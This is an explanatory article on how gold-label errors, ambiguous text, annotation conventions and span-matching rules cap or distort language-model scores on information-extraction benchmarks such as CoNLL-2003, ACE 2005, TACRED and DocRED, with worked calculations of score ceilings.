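# How label errors and annotation ambiguity limit measured language-model performance in information extraction

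## What an information-extraction score measures

Information extraction turns ordinary text into structured data, such as the people and companies a report names, the relations between them, the events they took part in, and the words that refer to the same thing. Researchers test a system on a benchmark, a collection of texts in which people have already marked the answers. These labels are called the gold annotation, and the system's score measures how closely its answers agree with them.

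A score of 100% would mean full agreement with the annotators, which is close to, but not the same as, a correct reading of the text. Annotators overlook names, some sentences support two readings, and every dataset has annotation rules that a careful reader could not guess. If a language model scores 75%, some of the missing 25 points may be due to the labels rather than the model's mistakes, but the score alone does not show how many.

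### Four tasks in one passage

A short invented news item is enough to show the main tasks:

> Leeds United hired Marta Keller on Monday. The Austrian coach held a meeting with players at the Leeds stadium. She once worked for Danubia Vienna.

Named entity recognition means finding the names in a text and giving each a type. CoNLL-2003, a set of English Reuters stories and German newspaper articles, became the standard test of this task. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, 2003) describes its four types: person, organisation, location, and miscellaneous for all other names. An annotator using this scheme would mark "Leeds United" and "Danubia Vienna" as organisations, "Marta Keller" as a person and "Austrian" as miscellaneous. The "Leeds" in "the Leeds stadium" is also a name, perhaps a location. "Monday" gets no label because the scheme excludes dates.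 The annotator also marks each name's span, which is its exact start and end in the text.

Relation extraction links pairs of entities by a relation from a fixed list. The passage contains two such links, which mark Marta Keller as an employee of Leeds United and of Danubia Vienna. To find the Danubia Vienna link, a reader has to know who "She" refers to and accept that a former employer still counts.

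Event extraction records what happened and who was involved. Each event has a type, a trigger and arguments. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACE (Automatic Content Extraction) English Annotation Guidelines for Events* (2005) defines an event's trigger as "the word that most clearly expresses its occurrence". The arguments are the participants and details such as time and place. Here "hired" is the trigger for a start-of-job event with Keller, Leeds United and Monday as arguments, and "meeting" is the trigger for a meeting between the coach and the players at the stadium.

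Coreference resolution groups the mentions that refer to the same entity or event. A mention is a stretch of text, and an entity is the thing in the world it refers to. "Marta Keller", "The Austrian coach" and "She" are three mentions of one entity, so they form one chain.

### Where the gold annotation comes from

Annotators work from written guidelines, which are long because many ordinary sentences need a ruling. The catalogue entry for the Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACE 2005 Multilingual Training Corpus* (2006) describes about 1,800 files in English, Arabic and Chinese, labelled for entities, relations and events. The English event guidelines alone run to more than seventy pages. One of their examples is a sentence about leaders who "held a meeting", where either "held" or "meeting" could reasonably be the trigger. The rule is to mark the noun whenever it can refer to the event by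 itself. ACE also defines entities more broadly than CoNLL does. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *Annotation Tasks and Specifications* lists seven types, including vehicles and weapons, and has annotators mark pronouns and common nouns as well as names. "She" and "players" would therefore belong in the gold annotation for entities under the ACE rules but would be mistakes under the CoNLL rules.

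Two people with the same guidelines still disagree, so careful projects have both label the text independently and then have someone settle the differences, a step called adjudication. *OntoNotes Release 5.0* (Weischedel, Pradhan and colleagues, 2012) describes a corpus of roughly 1.5 million words of English, plus smaller Chinese and Arabic parts, labelled for names, coreference and several layers of grammar and meaning. The team aimed for at least 90% agreement between annotators on every layer. Some of the coreference files were labelled by only one person, and the release lists them. Under BBN Technologies' *Co-reference Guidelines for English OntoNotes* (2007), annotators received text with most noun phrases already highlighted, based on an earlier grammatical analysis, and mainly had to decide which ones to link.

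Expert labour is expensive, so larger datasets often rely on crowd workers. TACRED is a set of 106,264 sentences, each with two marked phrases and a label. The label is one of 41 relations or, for about four fifths of the examples, "no relation". *Position-aware Attention and Supervised Data Improve Slot Filling* describes how Zhang, Zhong and colleagues built it using workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and some relations that professional annotators had already checked. According to their supplement, *TACRED Data Collection and Validation*, one task in ten was a check question with a known answer, and the work of anyone who failed more than a quarter of these was re-annotated. When five workers labelled the same 761 pairs, all five agreed on 74.2% of them. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 100% for perfect agreement, was 54.4%.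 Stanford NLP, the research group behind TACRED, now advises users to consider a later version with corrected labels.

Another method is to have a database or a model propose labels and people check them. *DocRED* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2019) used this method for 5,053 Wikipedia texts, in which a relation may span several sentences. An average text has 19.5 entities, which makes about 360 ordered pairs, and each pair could have any of 96 relations, too many possibilities to label from scratch. The team matched the names against Wikidata, a public database of facts, and gave annotators about 20 candidate relations per text from Wikidata and about 8 more from trained models. The annotators removed relations the text did not support, added any they saw were missing, and passed the result to more experienced colleagues for review. They kept 57.2% of Wikidata's suggestions and 48.2% of the models'.

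The weakness of this procedure is that annotators can miss true facts that neither the database nor the model proposed. They see the wrong suggestions they need to reject, but they have to notice missing facts unprompted. DocRED is still used despite this, and *Relation as a Prior* (2025) reports tests of a language-model method on both the original and a re-annotated version.

### Scoring an answer by hand

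The CoNLL-2003 organisers counted a name as correct "only if it is an exact match of the corresponding entity" in the gold file, so both span and type must agree. Suppose the gold file lists the five names in the passage, but the annotator labelled "Danubia Vienna" as a place, and a model returns four names.

| Gold annotation | Model output | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds United, organisation | Leeds United, organisation | true positive |
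| Marta Keller, person | Keller, person | false positive and false negative |
| Austrian, miscellaneous | nothing | false negative |
| Leeds, location | Leeds, organisation | false positive and false negative |
| Danubia Vienna, location | Danubia Vienna, organisation | false positive and false negative |

A true positive (TP) is an output that matches gold, a false positive (FP) is an output that does not, and a false negative (FN) is a gold label that no output matches. The three standard measures follow from these counts:

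- Precision, the share of outputs that match gold, is TP / (TP + FP) = 1/4 = 25%.
- Recall, the share of gold labels that the model found, is TP / (TP + FN) = 1/5 = 20%.
- F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 22%.

Ortmann (2022) points out in *Fine-Grained Error Analysis and Fair Evaluation of Labeled Spans* that F1 depends only on the true positives and the total number of errors. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is 2/9 here.

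In the "Keller" row, the model found the right person but returned only half the name. This counts as two errors, a false positive for "Keller" and a false negative for "Marta Keller". Omitting her would have removed the false positive and raised F1 to 25%. Returning only "Leeds United" would have raised it to 33%. Manning (2006), in *Doing Named Entity Recognition?*, pointed out this problem and counted how often it arose. On CoNLL-2003 development data, 649 of the 887 errors of Manning's own system were wrong types, wrong boundaries or both, and each of those is penalized at least twice. Soft matching, which also accepts spans close enough to gold, reduces the effect but requires deciding what counts as close.

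Exact match applies to the other tasks as well, with more parts to get right. *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2024) counts an extracted relation as correct only if the relation type and the spans of both entities are correct. The answer "Keller, employee of, Leeds United" would therefore fail because of the same missing first name. In TACRED, the two phrases are given, so the model only has to name the relation. An event argument needs the right span, role and event type. Coreference needs its own measures because the answer is a grouping, not a list of separate items.

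### When the model and the gold annotation disagree

Four of the five rows in the table contain an apparent error, meaning a disagreement between the model's output and the gold annotation, regardless of which is right. The scoring program counts them all as model errors. Anyone interpreting the score has to ask whether the model or the annotation is right in each case.

The model is right about "Danubia Vienna". The CoNLL-2003 guidelines class local sports clubs as organisations, so the gold label breaks the benchmark's rules. This kind of error, called label noise, also occurs in real data. Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024), in *CoNLL#*, changed the label of the Australian team Tasmania from location to organisation for the same reason. They also found a faulty sentence break in the middle of "National Basketball Association", which made it impossible to mark the name as one unit.

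The second "Leeds", by contrast, could refer to the football club that owns the stadium or the city where it stands, and the sentence does not settle which. Manning used the same phrase to illustrate that the right tag is not always clear. This is annotation ambiguity, where the text and rules together allow more than one defensible label. The ambiguity also affects other tasks, such as coreference resolution, where "Leeds" belongs in the same chain as "Leeds United" only if it refers to the club.

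An annotation convention is a choice among defensible labellings. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder chose to count nationality adjectives as named entities, with "Italian" as their example, so the label on "Austrian" reflects a convention rather than a mistake or a hard case. The ACE rule that makes "meeting" the trigger rather than "held" is also a convention, as is the TACRED instruction that a person remains an "employee" of a past employer.

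The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An editor can correct noise, and once "Danubia Vienna" is relabelled, the same model output scores 44%. Relabelling doesn't resolve an ambiguity, because another reader could reasonably prefer the original label, but the scorer can accept both answers, which raises the score to 67%. A convention can be added to the model's instructions, and if the model then returns "Austrian" as well, it scores 80%. The remaining error is "Keller", which the model got wrong.

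*Different Tastes of Entities* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examined 200 entities whose labels differed between the original CoNLL-2003 test set and a recent revision. It attributed 80% of the differences to changed guidelines, 10.5% to annotator error and 9.5% to ambiguous text. The share for guidelines is large partly because the revisers had deliberately changed some rules. In Bavarian text, error accounted for 67.2% of 64 disagreements between two annotators whose labels had not been adjudicated. These causes can be hard to tell apart. Two assessors who classified the same 50 English cases reached a kappa of about 62%, and they had most trouble deciding whether the text lacked information or the annotator lacked knowledge. For example, "William Hill" may be the businessman or the betting firm he founded.

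Asking annotators to explain their labels can make the distinction between error and ambiguity less arbitrary. *VariErr NLI* (2024) does this for the related task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Every label in the dataset comes with a written explanation, which people then judge as valid or invalid. If different labels for the same item have valid explanations, that points to real ambiguity, while a label with no valid explanation counts as an error.

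How much a benchmark's labelling conventions lower a model's score depends on how the model learned the task. A model fine-tuned on the benchmark's training labels learns from hundreds of nationality adjectives labelled as miscellaneous and will label the next one the same way. It can also learn patterns that contradict the guidelines. Rueda and colleagues describe sports listings such as "ANAHEIM AT BUFFALO", in which the annotators consistently labelled the second team as a location in both the training and test data.

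A zero-shot model gets instructions but no labelled examples from the benchmark, and the instructions often lack detail. The CoNLL-2003 prompt used by Han and colleagues names the four entity types and sets the answer format, but doesn't explain what "miscellaneous" covers. They found that the January 2024 version of GPT-4, used zero-shot, scored clearly below the best earlier systems, all of which had been trained on the benchmark datasets. The size of that gap is now out of date, but a stronger model given the same prompt would still have to guess how to label "Austrian".

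Han and colleagues found that the two most common types of error in ChatGPT's answers were missing a gold span and returning a span with no counterpart in the gold annotations. Together, these made up more than 60% of errors in most cases. The unmatched spans made the researchers doubt the quality of the annotation. The missed spans are harder to blame on the labels, unless, like "Austrian", they result from a rule that the prompt left out.

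## Calculating how far imperfect labels can hold a score down

In the Leeds passage, correcting one gold label raised the model's F1 from 22% to 44%. On a real benchmark, nobody knows exactly which labels are wrong, but an estimate of how many are wrong is enough to calculate the ceiling, the score that a system making no real errors would get.

### One label per item

The calculation is simplest for classification, where the model picks one label for each item, for example when deciding whether a sentence says a person works for a company. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy and *e* the share of gold labels that are wrong. Suppose there are only two labels and the model is no more likely to fail on the items the annotators got wrong than on any others.

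The model's answer then matches the gold label in two situations. Both are right with probability *a*(1 − *e*). Both are wrong with probability (1 − *a*)*e*, and with only two labels, two wrong answers are always the same answer. So:

observed accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

A perfect model has *a* = 1 and scores 1 − *e*, so if 6% of the gold labels are wrong, the ceiling is 94%. A weaker model loses slightly less than 6 points because some of its mistakes match mistakes in the gold labels. With a true accuracy of 90%, it would score 85.2%. Solving for *a* gives (observed accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*), which estimates true accuracy from a published score. With more than two labels, the model's wrong answers match wrong gold labels less often, so the second term shrinks.

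*TamilEOT* (2026) reports a ceiling of this kind for its dataset, which is for detecting when a speaker in a Tamil phone call has finished a turn. Each label was based on two sources of evidence. In a sample check, labels were 99.3% accurate where the sources agreed and 93.5% accurate where they disagreed. Weighted by their shares of the test set, these figures give a ceiling of 97.1%. The best model scored 86.13%. If the task is a two-way choice with independent errors, the formula puts that model's true accuracy at about 88.4%, so faulty labels account for only about 2 of the 14 points between its score and 100%. The check used 197 clips and one listener, who turned out to be wrong about three of them.

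Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved that 1 − *e* is the highest accuracy any classifier can reach on noisy labels, and that a classifier approaches it only as its accuracy on the true labels approaches 100%. The proof assumes that, within each true class, the correct label is more common than any particular wrong one, and that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on the item's true class, not on its text. Real annotators don't meet the second condition, which would require those who label 5% of organisations as locations to make that mistake as often with "Microsoft" as with "Leeds".

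The value of *e* is also too uncertain to support a ceiling quoted to a tenth of a point. Rücker and Akbik (2023), who corrected CoNLL-2003 to produce *CleanCoNLL*, cite one earlier team that found errors in 5.4% of the test sentences and another that put the test set's error rate at 7.5%. Rücker and Akbik themselves changed 9.4% of the test labels.

### Names, relations and events

In extraction the annotators also decide which items exist, so they can go wrong in three ways. Suppose a set of texts contains *N* true items. The gold annotation misses a share *m* of them, gives a share *w* the wrong type or span, and adds *sN* items that should not be there. A perfect system returns all *N* true items, of which *N*(1 − *m* − *w*) match. The gold list has *N*(1 − *m* + *s*) entries. The perfect system therefore gets:

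- Precision = 1 − *m* − *w*
- Recall = (1 − *m* − *w*) / (1 − *m* + *s*)
- F1 = 2(1 − *m* − *w*) / (2 − *m* + *s*)

The last line is twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the two lists.

With 1,000 true items, *m* = 0.04, *w* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.01, the annotators miss 40 items, mislabel 50 and add 10, so the gold list has 970 entries. The perfect system matches 910 of them. Its precision is 910/1,000 = 91.0%, its recall is 910/970 = 93.8%, and its F1 is 92.4%.

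Mislabelled items lower F1 the most because each one counts as two errors. Taken separately, the 5% of wrong labels would lower F1 by 5.0 points, the 4% of missing labels by 2.0, and the 1% of added labels by 0.5.

*NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) provides counts that can be used in these formulas. The study used 5,885 training sentences from CoNLL-2003, treated their CleanCoNLL labels (9,685 entities) as the truth, and compared several other sets of labels for the same sentences. F1 stays the same when the predictions and reference labels swap roles, so the F1 of a flawed set of labels against the truth is also the score a perfect system would get against the flawed labels.

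| Who or what made the labels | Labels | Correct labels | Perfect system's precision | Perfect system's recall | Perfect system's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CoNLL-2003 annotators | 9,644 | 9,129 | 94.3% | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| Automatic matching against databases of names | 7,329 | 5,846 | 60.4% | 79.8% | 68.7% |
| Crowd workers, majority vote | 7,188 | 5,352 | 55.3% | 74.5% | 63.4% |
| GPT-3.5, given one example | 11,349 | 5,726 | 59.1% | 50.5% | 54.4% |

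For the original annotators, the published error types are roughly *m* = 0.6%, *w* = 5.1% and *s* = 0.2%, and the formula gives the same 94.5%. The crowd workers mostly left names out, which lowers the perfect system's precision because the system returns names that the gold list lacks. GPT-3.5, now an old model, marked many ordinary nouns as names, which lowers recall. So when a published result has precision well below recall, the model may be returning false items or the annotators may have missed real ones. Missing labels are the main worry in datasets like DocRED.

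### Why a model can score above the ceiling

These ceilings hold for a system that makes no real errors. A system that makes the same errors as the annotators can beat them.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 gold labels are mistakes like the one in "ANAHEIM AT BUFFALO", where annotators habitually marked the second team as a location, and the rest are correct. A model that labels every name correctly scores 95%. A model that has learned the habit from the training data repeats all 50 mistakes, and if it also gets 20 other names wrong, it scores 98% although its true accuracy is 93%. In the classification formula, the chance that the model and the annotators are both wrong is no longer (1 − *a*)*e* and can be as large as *e*.

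Models trained on CoNLL-2003 appear to reproduce some of its label errors. If most of the 9.4% of test labels that Rücker and Akbik changed had the wrong type or span, a system that returned exactly the corrected labels would score about 91% F1 on the original test set. Two models they trained on the original labels scored 93.8% and 93.9%. Those models disagreed with only about 6% of the original test labels, so they must have reproduced at least a third of the labels that Rücker and Akbik changed.

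Random errors in training labels contain no pattern for a model to learn, so they lower its score less than human annotators' errors do. Merdjanovska and colleagues trained the same kind of model on different versions of the training labels and tested each on corrected labels. Training on corrected labels gave an F1 of 94.0%, and training on labels with 5.9% artificial, largely random noise gave 93.7%. Training on the original annotators' labels, which had 5.5% noise, gave only 89.8%.

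Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, used a simulation to compare random annotation mistakes with overuse of one label. They generated 3,000 items with known labels, corrupted the labels, and trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items. They then tested it on the other 1,000, against both the corrupted labels and the true ones. When the simulated annotators made random mistakes, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. When the annotators overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and at lower levels of agreement it scored higher against the corrupted labels than against the true ones. If the link between text and label was weak, this could happen even when annotators agreed with a kappa above 0.8, which many researchers take as a sign of good data.

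A fine-tuned model can therefore score above the ceiling by copying the annotators' habits from its training labels, but a zero-shot model has no training labels to copy from. Luck can also raise a score on a small test set. Chen and colleagues give a bound for 1,000 items under which measured accuracy can exceed long-run accuracy by up to 4.8 points at 99% confidence.

### Is agreement between annotators the ceiling?

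A machine can agree with people more than people agree with each other, as a short calculation shows. Many papers use a different figure as the ceiling, inter-annotator agreement, on the assumption that this is impossible.

If two annotators each label 90% of items correctly on a two-way task, with independent errors, both are right on 81% of items and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. A perfect model agrees with each annotator on the 90% of items that annotator labels correctly. A model that is right 95% of the time agrees with each of them on 86%. Under these assumptions, any model more accurate than the annotators will agree with them more often than they agree with each other.

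Combining several people's labels widens the gap between annotator agreement and a perfect model's score. A majority vote of three such annotators is right on 97.2% of items, so a perfect model scores 97.2% against it, while any two of the annotators still agree on only 82%.

The same holds for extraction. In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) describes the common way to measure agreement on spans, which is to treat one annotator's list as gold and the other's as model output, then calculate F1. If two annotators each miss a random 10% of the true items and make no other mistakes, their F1 against each other is 90.0%, while a perfect system scores 94.7% against either of them.

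Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the claim that agreement between annotators sets an upper limit on machine performance. They and a professional search service found six papers that made the claim, including one in which agreement "defines the upper limit on our ability to measure automated performance". None of the six cited a source. The search service also checked about 100 papers for counterexamples and found 20 systems, reported in six papers, that scored above the agreement between annotators. Their tasks included finding entities in clinical notes and detecting lies in court testimony. The median agreement was 0.75, and the median system score was 0.836.

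The searchers were looking for counterexamples, so the 20 systems can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Most of the comparisons are also between a system's F1 and a measure of agreement such as kappa. Boguslav and Cohen justify this by noting that when annotators mark spans, chance agreement is close to zero and kappa is then equivalent to F1. That argument works for entities in clinical notes but not for a yes-or-no judgement about lying, where people often agree by chance.

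*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) avoids the problem by scoring two simulated annotators and a model with the same measure. The annotators labelled items as positive or negative, and were more likely to choose positive when an item's single numerical feature had a higher value. Both labelled the same 100 test items, and each labelled half of 1,000 training items. A simple statistical model trained on their labels reached an average F1 of 0.67 against the annotators, who reached 0.58 against each other. The corresponding kappa values were about 0.35 and 0.16. The annotators labelled borderline items inconsistently, while the model learned which label was more likely and always chose it.

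A second, more realistic experiment varied whether the annotators had different thresholds for a positive label, how consistent they were, whether the model was noisy, and whether the annotators used a second feature that the model did not see. The model came out ahead in 46 of the 54 combinations. Different thresholds increased its lead, because it learned a compromise between the two annotators. The annotators came out ahead in the other eight combinations, all of which involved the hidden feature and seven of which also had a noisy model. Because Richie and colleagues chose the settings so that both outcomes would occur, 46 out of 54 is not an estimate of how often real models come out ahead. The hidden feature explains why the claim seemed true for so long, since older language models missed much of what annotators used to make their decisions.

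*Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) still calls human annotation "a clear upper bound on achievable performance", although it reports only that its own models fell below the human figure. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed with each other on 92.6% of annotations, and a language-model system agreed with them on 95.7%.

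### What agreement does limit

Agreement between annotators sets an upper limit on their accuracy. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, start from the fact that two people who are both right must agree. Suppose each is right with probability *p*, and one being right never makes the other less likely to be right. Then both are right at least *p*² of the time, so *p* cannot be higher than the square root of their agreement. If they agree 82% of the time, each is right at most 90.6% of the time, close to the 90% in the example above. If one of them labelled the test set alone, a perfect model would score at most 90.6% on it.

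Xu and colleagues used this limit to look for models that are more accurate than the average annotator. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs each labelled by five people, the stricter of their two estimates put the average annotator's accuracy at no more than 90.4%. The model SemBERT matched the combined human labels on 91.9% of items. For this to prove that SemBERT is better, its true accuracy must be at least 91.9%. It will be if, whenever the combined label is wrong, the model picks the true label at least as often as any particular wrong one. A model that has learned the annotators' mistakes breaks this condition, and SemBERT could have learned them because it was trained on SNLI's labels. Xu and colleagues could check their assumptions only on two artificial tasks about coloured shapes, and they recommend collecting some verified labels first.

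Very low agreement makes model scores hard to compare, but it doesn't necessarily hold them down. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.17 for people judging the outcomes of proposed research questions, and says this "caps everything". However, five models reached between 0.17 and 0.26 against a team of professional annotators, and two of the newest reached 0.60 against each other. With labels this unstable, nobody can tell whether a model that scores 0.26 is better than one that scores 0.17.

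Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) argue in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* that high agreement does not guarantee a good test set. They assume that annotators always agree on easy items and flip a coin on hard ones, and propose testing models only on items where all annotators agree. Suppose two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items, with both labels equally common, which gives a kappa of 0.8. Two coin flips match half the time, so the 100 disagreements suggest that the 900 agreed items include about 100 hard ones. At 95% confidence there could be as many as 125, or about 14% of the 900-item test set.

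If five annotators all agree on only 660 of 1,000 items, kappa is likely to be about 0.64, which many projects would consider too low. But five annotators guessing by coin flip all match only one time in 16, so at most 5% of the 660 agreed items are hard ones on which they matched by chance. That makes this test set cleaner than the one from the project with higher agreement.

But the cleaner set leaves out 340 items, so a score on it measures only how well a model handles the easier cases. The method also cannot detect mistakes that annotators share. If every annotator wrongly labels "BUFFALO" as a location, the item counts as easy.

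### When more than one label is defensible

The ceiling formulas assume that every item has one right answer. Chen and colleagues set aside items that don't as trivial, but such items are common in extraction. When an item is ambiguous and the gold annotation keeps only one of its labels, even a perfect reader has to guess which one.

If a share *q* of items has two equally likely labels, the reader guesses wrong on half of them, and the classification ceiling falls from 1 − *e* to 1 − *e* − *q*/2. In the extraction example, if 40 of the 910 matching items have a second defensible type, the perfect system matches only 890, and its F1 falls from 92.4% to 90.4%.

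The loss is smaller if annotators favor one of the two labels. If they choose it 80% of the time, a system that always gives that label is marked wrong on only 20% of the ambiguous items. But a zero-shot model has no labeled examples showing which label annotators favor, so it may give the other one.

Ambiguous cases remain in CleanCoNLL. Rücker and Akbik point out that "Atlanta" in "the flight to Atlanta" could be the city or the airport, and that "Florida Supreme Court" could be one organisation or a location followed by an organisation. They label named airports as organisations and generally keep the longer name. A model that hasn't learned these rules could reasonably return "Florida" and "Supreme Court" separately, which exact-match scoring would count as two false positives and a false negative.

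The same person may label the same item differently on another occasion. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), 16 crowd workers labelled the same items twice, two weeks apart. They repeated their own answer only 80.5% of the time when deciding whether a phrase referred to something, a judgement that is part of coreference annotation. The 19.5% that changed is not an estimate of *q* for a whole benchmark, because the experiment used only 50 items per task, selected for disagreement among earlier annotators, and some of the changes may be due to inattention.

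## Unclear span boundaries and the choice of matching rule

Two readers can agree that a text names a court and still disagree about which words make up the name. If one reader's answer is the reference label, a model that picks the other reader's words gets no credit under exact match. Looser matching rules allow some of these differences, and the choice of rule can change a score by tens of points.

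### Where a name or an event begins and ends

Many disagreements concern a word or two at the edge of a name. Annotators have to decide whether to include "the" in "the University of Michigan" and "Chancellor" in "Chancellor Ruiz". In medical text, they have to decide whether to include descriptive words. *DiZiNER* (2026), a paper on refining the instructions given to a model, includes a case where the gold annotation is "breast tissue" and the model at first returned "normal whole breast tissue".

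Datasets also differ on whether a date is part of a name. CoNLL#, a corrected version of the CoNLL-2003 test set, includes the year in "1993 World Cup". In an example from Han and colleagues, the annotators left the year out of "2021 PGA Europro Tour".

Datasets differ in how they count names when one name contains another. CleanCoNLL generally keeps the longer name, as in "Florida Supreme Court", but CoNLL# counts "UK Department of Transport" as two names. *IntLawNER* (Skura, Bouffanais and Wernli, 2026), a dataset of international legal texts, splits "Article 38, paragraph 5, of the Rules of Court" into two entities but keeps a whole case citation, including the names of the parties and the page number, as one. Other datasets, including ACE 2005, let annotators mark both the longer name and the one inside it, so a model has to return both.

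Event triggers can be one word or several. *DiCoRe* (2025) reports that only 2.8% of triggers in ACE have more than one word, compared with 54.6% in CASIE, a cybersecurity dataset. A system that returns only single words could therefore exactly match at most 97.2% of the triggers in ACE and 45.4% in CASIE. *TEXTEE* (Huang, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) found that some published event-extraction systems allow triggers of several words and others do not, which is one reason their reported scores are not directly comparable.

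### How often annotators choose the same boundaries

In medical text, most of the disagreement between annotators can come from span boundaries. In *Using text mining techniques to extract phenotypic information from the PhenoCHF corpus* (Alnazzawi, Thompson and colleagues, 2015), two doctors annotated the hospital discharge summaries of patients with heart failure. For signs and symptoms, the doctors' F1 against each other was 69% when boundaries had to match and 97% when the spans only had to overlap. In one case, one doctor marked "significant left atrial dilation" and the other marked "left atrial dilation". If one doctor's labels were the gold annotation, the other would score only 69% under exact match despite finding nearly all the same symptoms.

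Annotators sometimes disagree for reasons other than unclear boundaries. *A Study on Agreement in PICO Span Annotations* (Lee and Sun, 2019) compared how medical experts and crowd workers marked the participants, interventions and outcomes in the same 200 summaries of medical studies. The table gives the average F1 between two annotators from the same group.

| What they marked | Experts, exact | Experts, any overlap | Crowd workers, exact | Crowd workers, any overlap |
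|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 39.5% | 73.7% | 20.2% | 44.1% |
| Interventions | 57.6% | 75.8% | 13.7% | 28.2% |
| Outcomes | 35.7% | 71.3% | 7.8% | 25.6% |

The experts mostly marked the same passages but started or ended them at different words. When only one end of the span had to match, their agreement was between 65% and 73%. The crowd workers often marked different passages altogether, which a looser matching rule would still not count as matches.

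Softer matching also does little to reduce measured disagreement about interpretation. Alshammari, Phipps and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring medication safety narratives*, had two people annotate reports of medication errors in England's National Health Service. The annotators differed, for example, on whether to mark a drug name as "morphine" or "morphine sulfate". On the 15 reports about controlled drugs, allowing partial overlap raised agreement on entities from 85% to 92%, but agreement on details such as whether an action was intended rose only from 61% to 65%.

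Some boundary differences are trivial. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022) attributes part of its annotators' disagreement to punctuation and spaces, which a scoring program can strip before comparing spans.

### Five matching rules applied to the same answers

Take another invented sentence:

> Chancellor Ruiz of the University of Michigan was in Western Australia on Friday to watch Perth beat Sydney.

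Suppose the annotators leave titles and articles out of the spans and, following the CoNLL-2003 rules, label local sports teams as organisations. A model finds all five names but gets only one exactly right.

| Gold annotation | Model output |
|---|---|
| Ruiz, person | Chancellor Ruiz, person |
| University of Michigan, organisation | the University of Michigan, organisation |
| Western Australia, location | Australia, location |
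| Perth, organisation | Perth, location |
| Sydney, organisation | Sydney, organisation |

The next table scores these answers under five rules, all of which require the correct type.

| Matching rule | Outputs accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Sydney | 20% |
| The output contains the whole gold span and at most two extra words | Sydney, the University of Michigan, Chancellor Ruiz | 60% |
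| One span contains the other, and their similarity is above 0.5 | Sydney, the University of Michigan, Australia | 60% |
| Partial credit for shared characters | Sydney in full; the University of Michigan, Australia and Chancellor Ruiz in part | 66% |
| Any overlap | All except Perth | 80% |

Exact match is always the strictest of these rules, and any overlap is the most lenient. The order of the three in between depends on the answers.

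The two-extra-words rule comes from Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CMNIE*, a benchmark of Chinese military news. They reject shortened answers because these leave out part of what the annotators marked. The similarity rule comes from Han and colleagues. Both rules give the same score here, but the two-extra-words rule accepts the chancellor's title and rejects the shortened place name, while the similarity rule does the reverse.

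*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for partial credit. For precision, each output scores the share of its characters that lie inside the gold span. "Chancellor Ruiz" has 15 characters including the space, and "Ruiz" has 4, so this output scores 4/15. For recall, each gold span scores the share of its characters that the model returned, so "Western Australia" scores 9/17. Averaged over the five names, precision is 62% and recall is 71%.

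Names such as "relaxed" and "partial" do not specify a matching rule. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) uses "relaxed" for matching that ignores the type but still requires exact boundaries. This rule would count Perth and Sydney as correct and give this model a score of 40%. In TAB, a "partial" match requires the same starting point.

Thresholds vary too, even within one paper. *CondRelBench* (2026) scores a match by dividing the number of words two spans share by the number of words they cover together. It sets the threshold at 0.5 for relations and conditions in artificial text, but at 0.3 for medical abstracts and Reddit posts, because spans there can be longer and less regular. A three-word answer that contains a one-word gold span scores 0.33, so it passes only the lower threshold.

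### What softer matching did for GPT-4 and later models

Han and colleagues introduced their similarity rule after noticing that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often returned spans that contained the gold span or lay inside it. For each model output, their algorithm uses a Python text-comparison function to find the most similar gold span in the same sentence. It accepts the output if one span contains the other and their similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above 0.5. They then rescored GPT-4's zero-shot answers with this rule.

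| Task and dataset | GPT-4, exact match | GPT-4, soft matching | Best trained system, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, CoNLL-2003 | 72.30 | 74.29 | 94.6 |
| Entities, ACE 2005 | 24.68 | 33.51 | 87.5 |
| Event triggers, ACE 2005 | 41.62 | 45.94 | 77.1 |
| Event arguments, ACE 2005 | 29.43 | 41.20 | 73.5 |

Soft matching closed between 9% and 27% of GPT-4's gap to the best trained systems. These figures probably overstate how much GPT-4 catches up, because the trained systems were scored by exact match and their scores would also rise under soft matching. The gain on CoNLL-2003 was small because most errors there were of other kinds. Han and colleagues found that wrong boundaries made up 10.5% of errors on that dataset, while wrong types made up 24.7%.

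Newer studies also find that a looser matching rule raises the scores of zero-shot models but still leaves them below those of trained models. On CMNIE, the two-extra-words rule raised the zero-shot score of Llama-3.1-70B from 43.4% to 64.7% for event triggers and from 29.5% to 43.7% for arguments. Under exact match, the best trained models scored 70.3% for triggers and 53.9% for arguments, while zero-shot GPT-5.1 scored 39.4% and 31.8%.

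The human annotators' agreement shows that training can overcome much of this boundary difficulty. Before adjudication, the CMNIE annotators agreed with each other at an exact-match F1 of 87.4% for triggers and 74.6% for arguments. They had trained on the dataset's guidelines, whereas the zero-shot models received only descriptions of the labels.

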